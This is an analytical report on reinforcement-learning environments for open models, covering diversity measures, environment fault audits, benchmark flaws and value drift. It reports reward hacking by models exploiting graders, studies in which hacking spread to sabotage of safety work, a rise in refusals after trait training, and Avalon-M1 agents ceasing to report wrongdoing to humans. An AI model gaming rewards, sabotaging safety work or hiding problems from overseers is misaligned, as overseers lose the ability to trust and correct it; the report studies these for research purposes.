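The result depends much more on whether we count environments or tasks. The first formula gives only 1.8 when applied to shares of tasks, because science and education has most of them. The environment count reflects the run better, since the team sampled environments first, but it is still approximate because each environment's share kept changing.

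The effective number also depends on how the sectors are divided. If General Reasoning had divided software into two sectors of 24 environments, the effective number would have risen from 6.5 to 8.2 with no change in the training. Comparing Avalon-M1's 6.5 with a score for INTELLECT-3's six subjects would mean little because the two teams drew their categories differently.

This calculation measures only task diversity. An environment that rewards a trader for making the most money and one that rewards an adviser for protecting a client's savings would both count as financial services, although they encourage different attitudes to risk. A trading environment and a video game fall into different sectors, even if both reward the highest total.

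A measure of value diversity would need to classify environments by the standard they reward. Suppose 140 of the 147 rewarded correct answers or measurable success, and the other seven rewarded a quality on which people disagree. The effective number of standards would be about 1.2 out of a possible two, however many sectors the environments covered. This figure would not reflect any differences between the standards used in the seven. To include those, someone would have to read the seven reward functions and decide which differences mattered, and people with different values might not agree on the categories.

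### Nemotron 3, Hermes 4 and later Prime Intellect models

For other models, the strongest evidence that an environment was used in training is a training report that names it and describes its use. An announcement is weaker evidence, because a company may add an environment to its library, announce a partnership or commission tasks, and then leave the environment or tasks out of the final run.

Outside influence on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models is less well documented than NVIDIA's influence on other developers. NVIDIA supplied most of INTELLECT-3's supervised text, as well as Avalon-M1's base model and one of its proof collections. The most specific claim of outside influence on Nemotron 3 concerns 2,500 office-workflow tasks that Prime Intellect and NVIDIA built together. That claim comes from Prime Intellect, the supplier, and does not show what share of a released model's training used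 the tasks.

If a released Nemotron model was trained on these tasks, it would show that an outside company can contribute to a large developer's training by working with it directly. But NVIDIA helped build the tasks for its own use, so they would reflect a less independent view than tasks uploaded to the hub might.

Reasoning Gym's link to NVIDIA's ProRL research does not prove that any Nemotron 3 model trained on the collection. An environment's inclusion in NeMo Gym does not prove that a Nemotron 3 model trained on it either, because the maintainers can accept outside environments that are useful only for testing or for other people's models.

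Prime Intellect's role in the Nemotron Coalition, NVIDIA's partnership with other AI companies on open models, is even weaker evidence. A partner might provide environments, software, computing power or advice. An outside reward function would shape a Nemotron model only if a partner provided environments and NVIDIA trained on them.

**Hermes 4.** Nous Research owns Atropos and develops the Hermes models. If it accepts an outsider's environment into Atropos, that shows only that it found the code acceptable for the library. To link the environment to Hermes 4, we would also need to know that the company used it to train the model or to select its supervised examples. Nous Research's personality models have a clearer link to an environment, but that environment isn't from the community folder.

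When Senghaas and colleagues released INTELLECT-3 in November 2025, they said that they were still training it, with more emphasis on tasks that involve tools and many steps, and expected to release an improved version. They also repeated their plan to use a wider range of community environments. The model released in November had not had that extra training.

When Prime Intellect released its 23 tasksets in July 2026, it also published settings for training GLM-4.5-Air, one of Z.ai's models, on the Scale-SWE programming tasks. The training run took two days on six multi-GPU machines. This is good evidence that the company can train on an outside group's tasks. But Prime Intellect presents the run as an example for users, and its post does not name a released model that was trained on any of the 23 tasksets.

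Prime Intellect also uses other developers' models in its own products. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how the company's programming agent coordinated more than 2,000 copies of itself to rewrite its own code, using over 200 billion tokens from GLM-5.3, another Z.ai model. This doesn't rule out a newer INTELLECT model, but the hub's growth and the company's products are poor evidence of what any model was trained on.

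## Does checking environments for faults also decide their content?

Checking environments for faults can influence their content, even though most repairs are neutral. A leaked answer or a broken test spoils an environment whatever its author wanted the model to learn. But many checks compare an environment with a known solution or a published score, and environments about contested or local standards often have neither. This makes them harder to approve and easier for a coordinator to skip.

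### The main faults

General Reasoning's team found problems in nearly all the open environments it used for Avalon-M1, and in many of its own. Zarov and colleagues count the environment repositories that needed each kind of repair. The table gives four of their categories, which overlap.

| Fault | Effect on the reward | Repositories repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answer | The model receives part of the answer along with the task or feedback | 60 |
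| Broken task or faulty grading | Correct work fails, or no attempt can pass | 34 |
| Credit for a trivial answer | The same reply every time earns much of the score | 16 |
| Poorly designed reward | Losing or doing nothing can pay as well as winning | 11 |

Incomplete instructions cause similar trouble. Some tasks in R2E-Gym, one of the open software collections, had no description, so the model had to guess what the tests would require. A missing reference solution is a less obvious fault. An author can run a reference solution through the grader to confirm that the task is possible and that at least one right answer passes. In TMax-15K, a collection of terminal tasks, 982 tasks lacked the reference programs they needed.

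These faults can produce false positives, where an attempt earns a reward without doing the task, and false negatives, where correct work earns nothing. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug. Two correct fixes pass, a third fails because the test is too strict, one shortcut passes and four bad attempts fail. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The shortcut has an advantage of 0.625, the same as the two correct fixes that passed, while the rejected correct fix has −0.375, the same as the bad attempts. Training makes the shortcut more likely and the rejected correct fix less likely.

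Random grading errors do less harm than consistent ones. If a grader passes 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones at random, correct attempts still earn 0.8 more reward on average, so training still favors correct answers, though it is slower. If the grader always accepts one kind of wrong answer, the model can learn to give that answer every time.

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) compares a model called River-8B with one trained on 3,500 randomly chosen TMax environments that nobody had filtered for faults. The second model did clearly worse on average across four benchmarks. This is some evidence that leaving faults in harms training, though the two training sets may also have differed in other ways.

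Contributors can find some faults themselves. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) describe an environment they built for Prime Intellect's platform, with 1,877 tasks about diagnosing failed training jobs. In an early version, the prompts gave away so much that a simple keyword search scored a perfect 1.000. After Sagtani and Garg removed the clues, the same search scored 0.296.

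### The Avalon-M1 audit

Zarov and colleagues checked their environments before training and audited them every one to three days throughout the run, covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions each time. They looked for errors, signs of leaked answers and large groups of sessions with exactly the same score. They also examined the three best sessions in each environment to see whether the model had really done the work. In total, they made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories.

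General Reasoning built most of the 147 environments itself, so at most 73 came from outsiders. If each environment had its own repository, at least 41 of the 114 repaired repositories were the company's own. Careful professionals evidently make these mistakes too, so a fault in a volunteer's environment is weak evidence of carelessness.

The team missed many faults in the code and discovered them only from the model's attempts. When the team closed one shortcut, the model often found another. This makes auditing much easier for a coordinator, who can watch thousands of attempts by an increasingly capable model, than for a contributor who can run only ten.

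Repairs can also go wrong. In 23 repositories, the team had to correct checks that blocked honest work or graders that hid results. Technical failures caused further problems. If an environment returns 0 because its machine ran out of memory, training treats the attempt as bad. Zarov and colleagues warn that such false zeros are related to what the model was doing, so they bias training as well as add noise to it. A model could learn to avoid a good method because that method tends to crash the machine.

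### What OpenAI found in two benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks in which a model fixes a bug or adds a feature in a public Python project. OpenAI selected the tasks in 2024 through an unusually thorough review, in which three experts examined each of 1,699 candidates. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many faulty tasks remained. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement.

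| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 public tasks |
| Tasks chosen for close review | 138 that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs | 286 that an automatic filter flagged after screening all 731 |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task | AI agents supervised by a researcher and, separately, five engineers per task |
| Tasks judged faulty | 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 | 200 in the agent review, 249 in the engineers' review |
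| Share of the whole set | At least 16% | 27% or 34% |

The 59.4% figure comes from tasks that OpenAI picked because a strong model often failed them, so it does not apply to all of SWE-bench Verified. Tests that reject correct work make a task look hard, so tasks with such tests were more likely to enter the sample. About 36% of the audited tasks had tests that required solution details that didn't matter, and about 19% had tests for features missing from the description. For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI screened the whole public set but did not closely review the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so it could have missed faults there.

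Models had passed up to 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, but even on the lower estimate of faults, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound. A model with the top score must therefore have passed faulty tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the set. Some faulty tasks had tests that were too loose, and models may also have remembered solutions. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could recall solutions or exact wording from some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped it because some models copied existing solutions.

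By choosing difficult tasks, OpenAI would have missed many tests that are too easy to satisfy. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for such tests in 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two software projects. Rajan asked an AI model for wrong fixes that would pass the tests, then checked whether they behaved differently from the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 4 found passing fixes that behaved differently for 22% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for 58% on average over three runs. An unchanged environment can therefore pass one audit and fail a later one because the models used to test it have improved.

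Rajan also examined successful attempts that other teams had used as training examples. An AI reviewer judged that the tests had rewarded wrong fixes in 6.9% of 873 SWE-smith attempts whose code differed from the reference fix, and in 5.4% of 485 such attempts from R2E-Gym. No person labelled these cases, so the percentages are less certain than they look. These error rates matter because both collections are widely used. SWE-smith is the largest taskset in Prime Intellect's July release, and General Reasoning trained Avalon-M1 partly on R2E-Gym.

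Repairing a benchmark takes a lot of work and may still leave faults. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours on a second version, repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the new version and found that 23 still accepted a wrong fix.

### What acceptance tests show

An acceptance test is a condition that an environment has to meet before someone approves it. Different tests catch different faults.

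| Test | What a pass shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The environment loads and completes a few attempts | The code works | The reward could be meaningless |
| A reference solution earns full marks | The task is possible | The grader may reject other correct solutions or accept wrong ones |
| Trivial answers score about zero | The easiest shortcuts don't pay | Cleverer shortcuts may |
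| The environment reproduces known scores | It closely matches the original | It may have copied the original's faults |
| Reward rises in a short training run | A particular model can learn to score higher | The score may not measure the intended task |

Prime Intellect's larger bounties for rebuilding established benchmarks require contributors to reproduce known scores, which can penalise improvements. Suppose a contributor rebuilt SWE-bench Verified and repaired the 82 tasks that OpenAI judged faulty. A model that had solved 400 of the 418 other tasks and none of the 82 would have a published score of 80%. If it also solved 60 of the repaired tasks, its new score would be 92%. The contributor would miss the target because the environment was better. It would be safer to submit a faithful copy first and release the repaired version separately.

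Training a small model is a more demanding test. Senghaas and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on INTELLECT-3's web-research environment, and its average reward rose over 122 steps of reinforcement learning, or roughly 62,000 attempts. They said this demonstrated the environment's "correctness and usability".

The training run does show that the environment is usable. The software worked throughout, attempts at the same question earned different rewards, and the model learned to earn more. But the reward could also have risen if the answer key contained errors or the grader accepted vague answers. To show that the environment rewards correct answers, someone would need to check a sample of high-scoring answers independently.

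An experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) illustrates the difference. A model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits and return all 12, but the reward function checks only the last pair. Every digit is a 1 or a 2, so a random 12-digit answer has a one in four chance of earning the reward and a one in 4,096 chance of being right. The researchers know the right answers, so they can track reward and correctness separately. Someone who saw only the reward curve could not tell whether the model had learned the whole task or only how to get the last pair right.

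Even if the model learned exactly what the author intended, a rising reward would not show that the author's aim was right. A rubric that rewarded flattery could pass both this test and the hub's automatic check.

A flat curve is also ambiguous. Sagtani and Garg's environment has an exact grader that uses no judge model. Sixty steps of reinforcement learning raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on the hard tasks only from 0.309 to 0.325, whereas supervised training on 1,200 example solutions raised it to 0.828. A longer run or a larger model might have learned more from the reward, but a reviewer who saw only the flat curve could easily have blamed the environment.

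This matters for OpenEnv's planned automatic tests, which Hugging Face says are meant to measure an environment's quality and its "contribution to model learning". The proposal by zkwentz and colleagues lists resistance to reward hacking among the conditions for a useful environment, but none of its 11 tests directly measures it. Ten cover matters such as packaging, start-up and resource limits, and the eleventh is the short training run. An environment with an easy shortcut might do very well on that run, since shortcuts are often quick to learn.

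### Is checking neutral?

There is a good argument that checking an environment for faults doesn't decide its content. Whatever authors value, they want high rewards to go to the behaviour they had in mind. Two authors who disagree about whether a model should recommend lending money to a relative would both want to know if their judge model was just rewarding long replies. Repairing that fault helps each author without taking a side. Faults also matter beyond the task if, as some researchers have found, reward hacking can spread into wider misbehaviour.

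Malicious contributions strengthen the case for checks. An environment is a program that other people install, and according to Mintlify's guide it may need access to their passwords for paid services. A contributor could include harmful code, or quietly reward a model for favouring a product. Isolation, signed builds and a list of the software inside each package reduce the risk from harmful code, and zkwentz and colleagues propose the last two. To find a hidden bias, someone has to read the reward function and examine the attempts it favours, because a biased environment can run perfectly and produce a steadily rising reward.

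The reply is that these checks work best when the correct answer is already known. A contributor who converts a mathematics benchmark can point to reference answers and published scores, but someone who writes an environment about how to offer condolences in a particular community has no published score to reproduce. A reviewer from outside that community may not be able to tell a faulty rubric from an unfamiliar custom.

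A rule that treats disagreement as a fault would make this worse. Suppose five reviewers independently judge the best reply to each task, and the hub keeps only tasks on which all five agree. A task on which 95% of people would give the same answer has a 77% chance of being kept. If people split 60:40, the chance is 9%. A collection that started with 10% contested tasks would end up with about 1%. This would happen without anyone deciding to remove contested subjects, and each rejection would look like a sensible response to ambiguity.

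Even technical repairs sometimes involve a choice about values. For some tasks that ask whether an item is valid, Zarov and colleagues prevented trivial answers from scoring well by using Youden's *J*:

*J* = share of valid items accepted + share of invalid items rejected − 1

If 93 of 100 items are invalid, always answering "invalid" is right 93% of the time, but its *J* is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. *J* therefore gives no credit for always choosing the more common answer, but a mistake on a valid item also lowers it about 13 times as much as a mistake on an invalid one. Many authors would welcome that if the seven valid items were medical emergencies, but it would distort what the author cared about if they were harmless oddities.

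Zarov and colleagues also recommend that doing nothing score about zero. That is reasonable for a programming task, but in an environment about when to stay out of a family argument, doing nothing may be the right answer. The environment's author could satisfy the rule by adding cases where the model should step in, but this would change the environment.

A known answer is also not always the best one. Rajan used reference fixes to decide which patches behaved wrongly, but found 15 cases where the model's fix followed the task description more closely than the reference did. In software, people can usually settle such a case by rereading the description, but there may be no equivalent to consult for a disputed question of manners.

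The reply does not show that today's checks ban contested environments, since anyone can still upload one to Prime Intellect's hub and the rule about known scores applies only to rebuilt benchmarks. Checks influence which environments get used when a coordinator has to choose a few from hundreds. Reviewers had covered only about a fifth of the hub by October 2025, and a cautious coordinator will prefer an environment with good test results to one that nobody knew how to test. Checking is close to neutral when reviewers ask whether an environment rewards what its author says it rewards, but it becomes a decision about content when they require the author's standard to match one that is already widely accepted.

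### Making the decisions fairer

**Published criteria.** Contributors need to know what reviewers will accept. Prime Intellect publishes some rules for bounties, but its October 2025 post also asked partners for help with "formalizing validation criteria". A would-be contributor to a $200 Prime Intellect bounty had to ask on its Algora page, *IF-RLVR/Bench*, what the company expected them to deliver. *Review Environments*, Prime Intellect's instructions for auditing packages, lists correctness, robustness and compatibility as its aims. Those are useful, but a contributor with an unusual standard would also need to know what counts as correct when there is no agreed answer.

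A hub could record whether an environment is valid separately from whether a coordinator wants to use it. To check validity, the environment's author would state its aim and whose standard it represents. People who hold that standard would then score a sample of replies without seeing the environment's rewards. An environment meant to represent parents' views on school phone bans would pass if its rewards matched parents' ratings, even if teachers disagreed. A coordinator could still leave it out, but would have to give a reason other than poor quality.

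**Outside reviewers.** Prime Intellect has invited other organisations to volunteer reviewers' time. OpenEnv's committee could appoint some, though several of its members would have interests of their own. Reviewers also need to know the subject. Experienced engineers were a sensible choice for OpenAI's audits, but they would have no special authority on how to write condolences. AI reviewers are cheaper but less dependable. When Rajan had two models review 169 doubtful software fixes, they agreed in only 79% of cases on whether the fix was wrong.

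**Appeals.** A contributor should be able to challenge a rejection, and a user should be able to challenge an approval. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents an independent audit of the whole benchmark and judges 15% to 24% of its tasks unsolvable. The maintainers did not reply when the auditor reported the problem. A workable appeal would need a deadline, a written reason and a reviewer who had not made the original decision. The reviewer could order a new test or correct the environment's validity record, but under the hubs' current rules could not make a coordinator train on the environment.

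## Does training on more varied environments change what a model values?

Rewards can change a model's behavior far beyond the tasks it trains on, but there is little evidence that training on more varied environments does the same. In an OpenAI experiment, rewarding traits such as honesty and fairness in 5% of the training mix improved the model's results on most of 53 tests. Using the same prompts with an ordinary helpfulness reward made no significant difference. None of the most relevant studies measured how a model's values change with the number of environments or who wrote them.

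### How researchers measure a change in values

Researchers can't inspect a model's values directly, so they infer them from its answers and actions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' positions on 550 contested questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. A model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each reply supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. They measured drift as the change in a topic's average probabilities between two points in training. For instance, if a model's average probability of supporting immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45, its support has drifted by 0.15. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 replies and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

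Other measures detect different things.

| What researchers measure | How they do it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Positions on contested questions | Classify free replies as for, against or neutral | The reasons for a position |
| Choices in dilemmas | Ask how far the model endorses an action | The choice may change with the format of the question |
| Political and cultural surveys | Compare the model's answers with a population's | A survey answer may not predict the advice a user gets |
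| Variety of open-ended answers | Sample many replies and compare them | Varied wording can express a single viewpoint |
| Behaviour under oversight | Simulate a situation in which something is wrong | The model may behave differently in real use |

The format of a question can greatly change the values a model expresses. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compares 11 models with people on scenarios about restricting rights. None of the models differed significantly from the people when choosing a number on a five-point scale, but nine did when answering in their own words, and seven endorsed restrictions more often than people did. The human group was only four computer science students, who gave identical ratings 21% of the time, so it is a weak guide to what people think. Even so, a developer who used only the rating scale would have missed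 the change between formats.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names OpinionsQA and GlobalOpinionsQA as two widely used sets of survey questions. A close match with people's answers can mislead, because a model can reach the same answer by applying different values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of decisions in organisations, describes a subject where models were about equally accurate but differed greatly in how well they followed the organisation's decision process.

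### Three senses of pluralism

"Pluralistic" can describe at least three different models. Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define them as follows:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when someone asks it to.
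- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

If users ask whether to lend a relative a large sum, an Overton-pluralistic model sets out the reasonable positions in one reply. A steerable model answers as a cautious accountant or a generous aunt would, depending on the request. A distributional model might advise 60% of users to lend and 40% to refuse, if that is how the population divides.

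Each sense needs its own test. *VITAL* (2025), a set of health questions, scores Overton pluralism by the percentage of relevant values that a reply covers, and steerability by how often the reply keeps to the requested perspective. For distributional pluralism, it uses the Jensen–Shannon distance between the people's answers, *P*, and the model's, *Q*. If *M* is the average of the two distributions, then

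distance = √{[KL(*P*‖*M*) + KL(*Q*‖*M*)] / 2}

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With base-2 logarithms, the distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. Suppose 60% of people would give a clear recommendation about the loan and 40% would set out both sides. A model that always makes a recommendation is at a distance of 0.49 from them. One that does so 88% of the time is at 0.28. A model that always sets out both sides is at 0.63, the worst of the three, although it could be perfect in the Overton sense. Someone who claims that an environment makes a model more pluralistic therefore has to specify the sense.

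### Narrow rewards with wide effects

A faulty environment can affect more than the skill its author meant to teach. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave models facts about reward hacks during pretraining, then trained them in environments they could hack. The models reliably learned to exploit the rewards. At about the same point in training, they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment.

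*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Misalignment rose only in runs where the model learned to hack. When the training prompts presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour, a technique called inoculation prompting, models that hacked had misalignment scores close to those of models that never hacked. An environment's prompts can therefore change a model's disposition even when the reward function stays the same.

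The researchers also trained the model beforehand on documents expressing this idea. Its answers then supported the idea, even under adversarial questioning, but the training did not protect it the way the prompts had. A developer who had checked only those answers would have expected the documents to work.

*School of Reward Hacks*, a study cited in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), found that hacking even harmless tasks can lead to misaligned behaviour elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* also warns that common remedies can leave the misbehaviour hidden until something in the context triggers it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the research, offers one possible explanation: in some cases, a model that exploits one flaw may learn a more general habit of pursuing whatever an evaluator will reward.

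Good behaviour can spread too. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI chose 15 traits, including honesty, fairness and openness to correction. They had a language model write realistic conversations that tested these traits in 12 subject areas, and criteria for a good reply to each conversation. They replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement-learning mix with these conversations. The baseline model had the same amount of training on the standard mix alone.

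| What the team put in 5% of the mix | Tests | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in 12 subject areas, with rewards for the traits | 53 tests of alignment, safety and health | Better on 44, with 30 significant improvements and three significant declines |
| Health conversations only, with rewards for the traits | 19 tests outside health | Better on 17, with 14 significant improvements and one significant decline |
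| The conversations in 12 subject areas, with a reward for general helpfulness | 10 representative tests | No significant improvements |

The trait rewards produced significant improvements on seven of the same 10 representative tests. The prompts were identical, so the scoring rule must account for most of the difference. The health-only result also shows that training doesn't need to cover many subjects to have a broad effect. The model trained in good behaviour only through medical conversations scored 0.400 on a test of resisting reward hacks in impossible coding tasks, compared with 0.136 for the baseline.

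Some of this improvement could have come from greater caution. The model trained on the traits refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% in everyday chats, compared with 1.5%. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at cases where neither model refused, the model trained on the traits still did better than the baseline on 19 of 20 tests.

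The result is encouraging for contributors because 5% of a training mix can be enough to change a model's general behaviour. But OpenAI's staff chose all the traits, wrote the instructions for the conversations and decided how much of the mix to devote to them. They trained the model towards one set of standards and did not try to combine conflicting ones. Most people want a model to be honest, so the experiment provides little evidence about traits on which people disagree. Jagadeesh and colleagues write that the choice of values for advanced AI should draw on public deliberation.

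### Avalon-M1's safety tests

Training Avalon-M1 on 147 environments did not prevent a decline in one important kind of behaviour. Zarov and colleagues tested ten versions of the model, saved between steps 50 and 200 of reinforcement learning, in three simulated workplaces. They ran each scenario 30 times per version.

| Scenario | Harmful act | Reporting to humans at step 50 | Reporting to humans later |
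|---|---|---|---|
| Agents could take control from a human committee | No agent did so | All runs | At most 7% of runs from step 100 |
| Engineers are asked to sign a doctored safety report | At least 99% refused | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190 and 53% at step 200 |
| Other agents urge a cyberattack to gain credit in an evaluation | No agent took part | 77% of runs | 0–3% of runs from step 150 |

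The model kept refusing to do harm but mostly stopped telling anyone about it in two of the three scenarios. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluation team in 97–100% of runs up to step 180. Agents usually thought of reporting but didn't do it. Researchers could easily have missed this if they had only surveyed the model on whether people should report wrongdoing.

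Each version was run 30 times, so a version with no reports could have a true reporting rate of up to about 11%. The cyberattack test also changed slightly near the end, when the agents urging the attack ran on a different version of the model. Reporting had almost disappeared by then, so the change can't explain most of the decline.

Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded the model for telling outsiders about a problem. Their experiments don't isolate this cause, and a missing reward alone would not explain why engineers' reporting recovered after step 170. Pressure to finish tasks quickly or the group's shared reward might also have contributed. The team first tested the model at step 50, so they have no measurement from before reinforcement learning, and they did not train a comparison model on fewer environments. We therefore can't tell whether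 the variety of Avalon-M1's environments lessened or worsened the decline.

If the missing-reward explanation is right, more environments about finance or software wouldn't help, but an environment that rewarded appropriate reporting might. Zarov and colleagues plan to try this. The reward would also have to penalise false alarms, or the model might learn to report everything.

### Which stage of training narrows a model's answers?

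If reinforcement learning made a model's answers more alike, training on more environments could narrow the range of views the model expresses. The evidence suggests that supervised fine-tuning usually affects that range more than reinforcement learning does.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examined 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released copies from each stage of training. Each version generated 16 replies to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks. The researchers converted the replies to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how far apart the embeddings were. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained.

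| Version of Olmo 3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before it answers | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero, which skips the two earlier stages | – | – | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety before preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of replies with one marked as better. It lost that variety when it imitated examples from just two other models. One of them was DeepSeek-R1, which INTELLECT-3 also imitated, so INTELLECT-3 may also have lost much of its variety before reinforcement learning.

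Bhatia and colleagues found something similar when they measured models' positions on contested questions. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on two popular sets of examples. Training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the smallest Llama model's probability of staying neutral on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic set, barely changed that probability but raised the model's probability of supporting immigration by 0.15.

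Ordinary preference training afterwards usually changed these positions much less, although one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. The preferred and rejected replies in the data mostly expressed the same values, so they provided little signal for changing the model's position. Preference training had a larger effect when Bhatia and colleagues constructed pairs that clearly differed in values. They did not test verifiable rewards, but the same problem would arise in an environment whenever all of a model's attempts took the same side.

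Reinforcement learning can still reduce the variety of a model's outputs. *BODHI* (2026) compares models from four families before and after training on verifiable rewards. After training, the models spread their probability over fewer continuations with different meanings. Part of this reduction was useful because the models gave less probability to invalid steps, but some of it came from narrowing among correct answers. In the Olmo 3 study, that narrowing accounted for under 10% of the lost variety on one programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions.

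*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) blames continued training on problems the model can already solve. A common measure, pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. For a problem with solve rate *s*, it is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

Suppose training raises the solve rate on one problem from 50% to 95% and lowers it on another from 5% to 0.5%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 27.5% to 47.8%. But with 32 attempts at each problem, the average chance of finding a solution falls from 90% to 57%. The model looks better in everyday use but has nearly lost an approach that used to work occasionally. Coordinators use difficulty filters to drop mastered tasks for efficiency, and these filters should also reduce this problem, which could help protect variety.

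Narrowing can also affect a model's disposition. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that training with verifiable rewards can make models answer confidently where they previously abstained, so some apparent gains come from answering more often. This fits the earlier concern that models learn to guess when an environment gives no credit for admitting uncertainty.

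The RL-Zero models are the closest thing to a comparison of environments. Olmo's developers trained separate copies of one base model with rewards for mathematics, programming, following instructions or general tasks. Karouzos and colleagues then measured how varied the models' replies were to questions from PRISM, a collection in which people from many countries ask models about values.

| Reward used to train the copy | Share of the base model's variety kept on PRISM |
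|---|---|
| Following instructions | 98% |
| Mathematics | 96%, or 98% in a later version with more training |
| General tasks | 91% |
| Programming | 90%, or 97% in a later version with more training |

Training on the general rewards didn't preserve more variety than training on mathematics alone, which is weak evidence against the idea that a broader mix keeps a model's answers varied. But the two programming models differ from each other about as much as the first programming model differs from the first mathematics model, so most of these gaps could be chance. The measure also doesn't identify which viewpoints a model lost, and Karouzos and colleagues point out that a model could produce varied replies while dropping some perspectives entirely. RL-Zero's variety also came with lower accuracy, as these models solved only 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems, against 93% for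 Think.

### Similarity between different developers' models

Contributors can't add much variety if the models they use to write examples and score attempts all produce similar answers and give high scores to the same kinds of answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor about time". It reported detailed results for 25 of them, which answered 100 requests 50 times each. In 79% of cases, one model's replies to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Average similarity between replies from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

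Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures exaggerate the effect. Jiang and colleagues had compared the figures with the similarity of replies to unrelated requests, which is naturally very low. An embedding model will score two metaphors about time as similar even if they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. The original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained, but neither team collected human replies to show how much similarity is normal.

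Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the claim that the time metaphors formed just two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In their own sample of 750 replies from 15 newer models, 80.5% mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver, with many rarer comparisons. This is still a striking concentration, but because the models do produce rarer comparisons, a suitable prompt can bring out more of them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased variety. But Karouzos and colleagues found that turning off Think's reasoning did not restore the variety of its answers.

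Embedding similarity is also an imperfect substitute for human judgement. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), its correlation with people's ratings of 90 pairs of replies was 0.40, compared with 0.61 for a simple measure of word overlap. The study's 18 models did tend to express similar meanings in different words, which supports one of Jiang and colleagues' main observations.

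In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoided embeddings by asking 105 models for single words. Each model received 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees. When the models could choose any word, 46% of answers were "serendipity". People had answered 20 of the same questions in earlier research, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's on 18 of them. In three open models with saved versions from different training stages, supervised fine-tuning moved the answers furthest towards the common ones, and later stages changed little. This agrees with the Olmo 3 and *Value Drifts* results.

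Nous Research's Hermes 4 70B was the second most unusual of the 105 models. Judged by what the other models said, its answers were about six times less likely than those of Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model. Parikh groups Hermes 4 70B with models trained to have distinctive personas. It answered only 31 of the 96 questions, and nothing in the census links its unusual answers to any environment.

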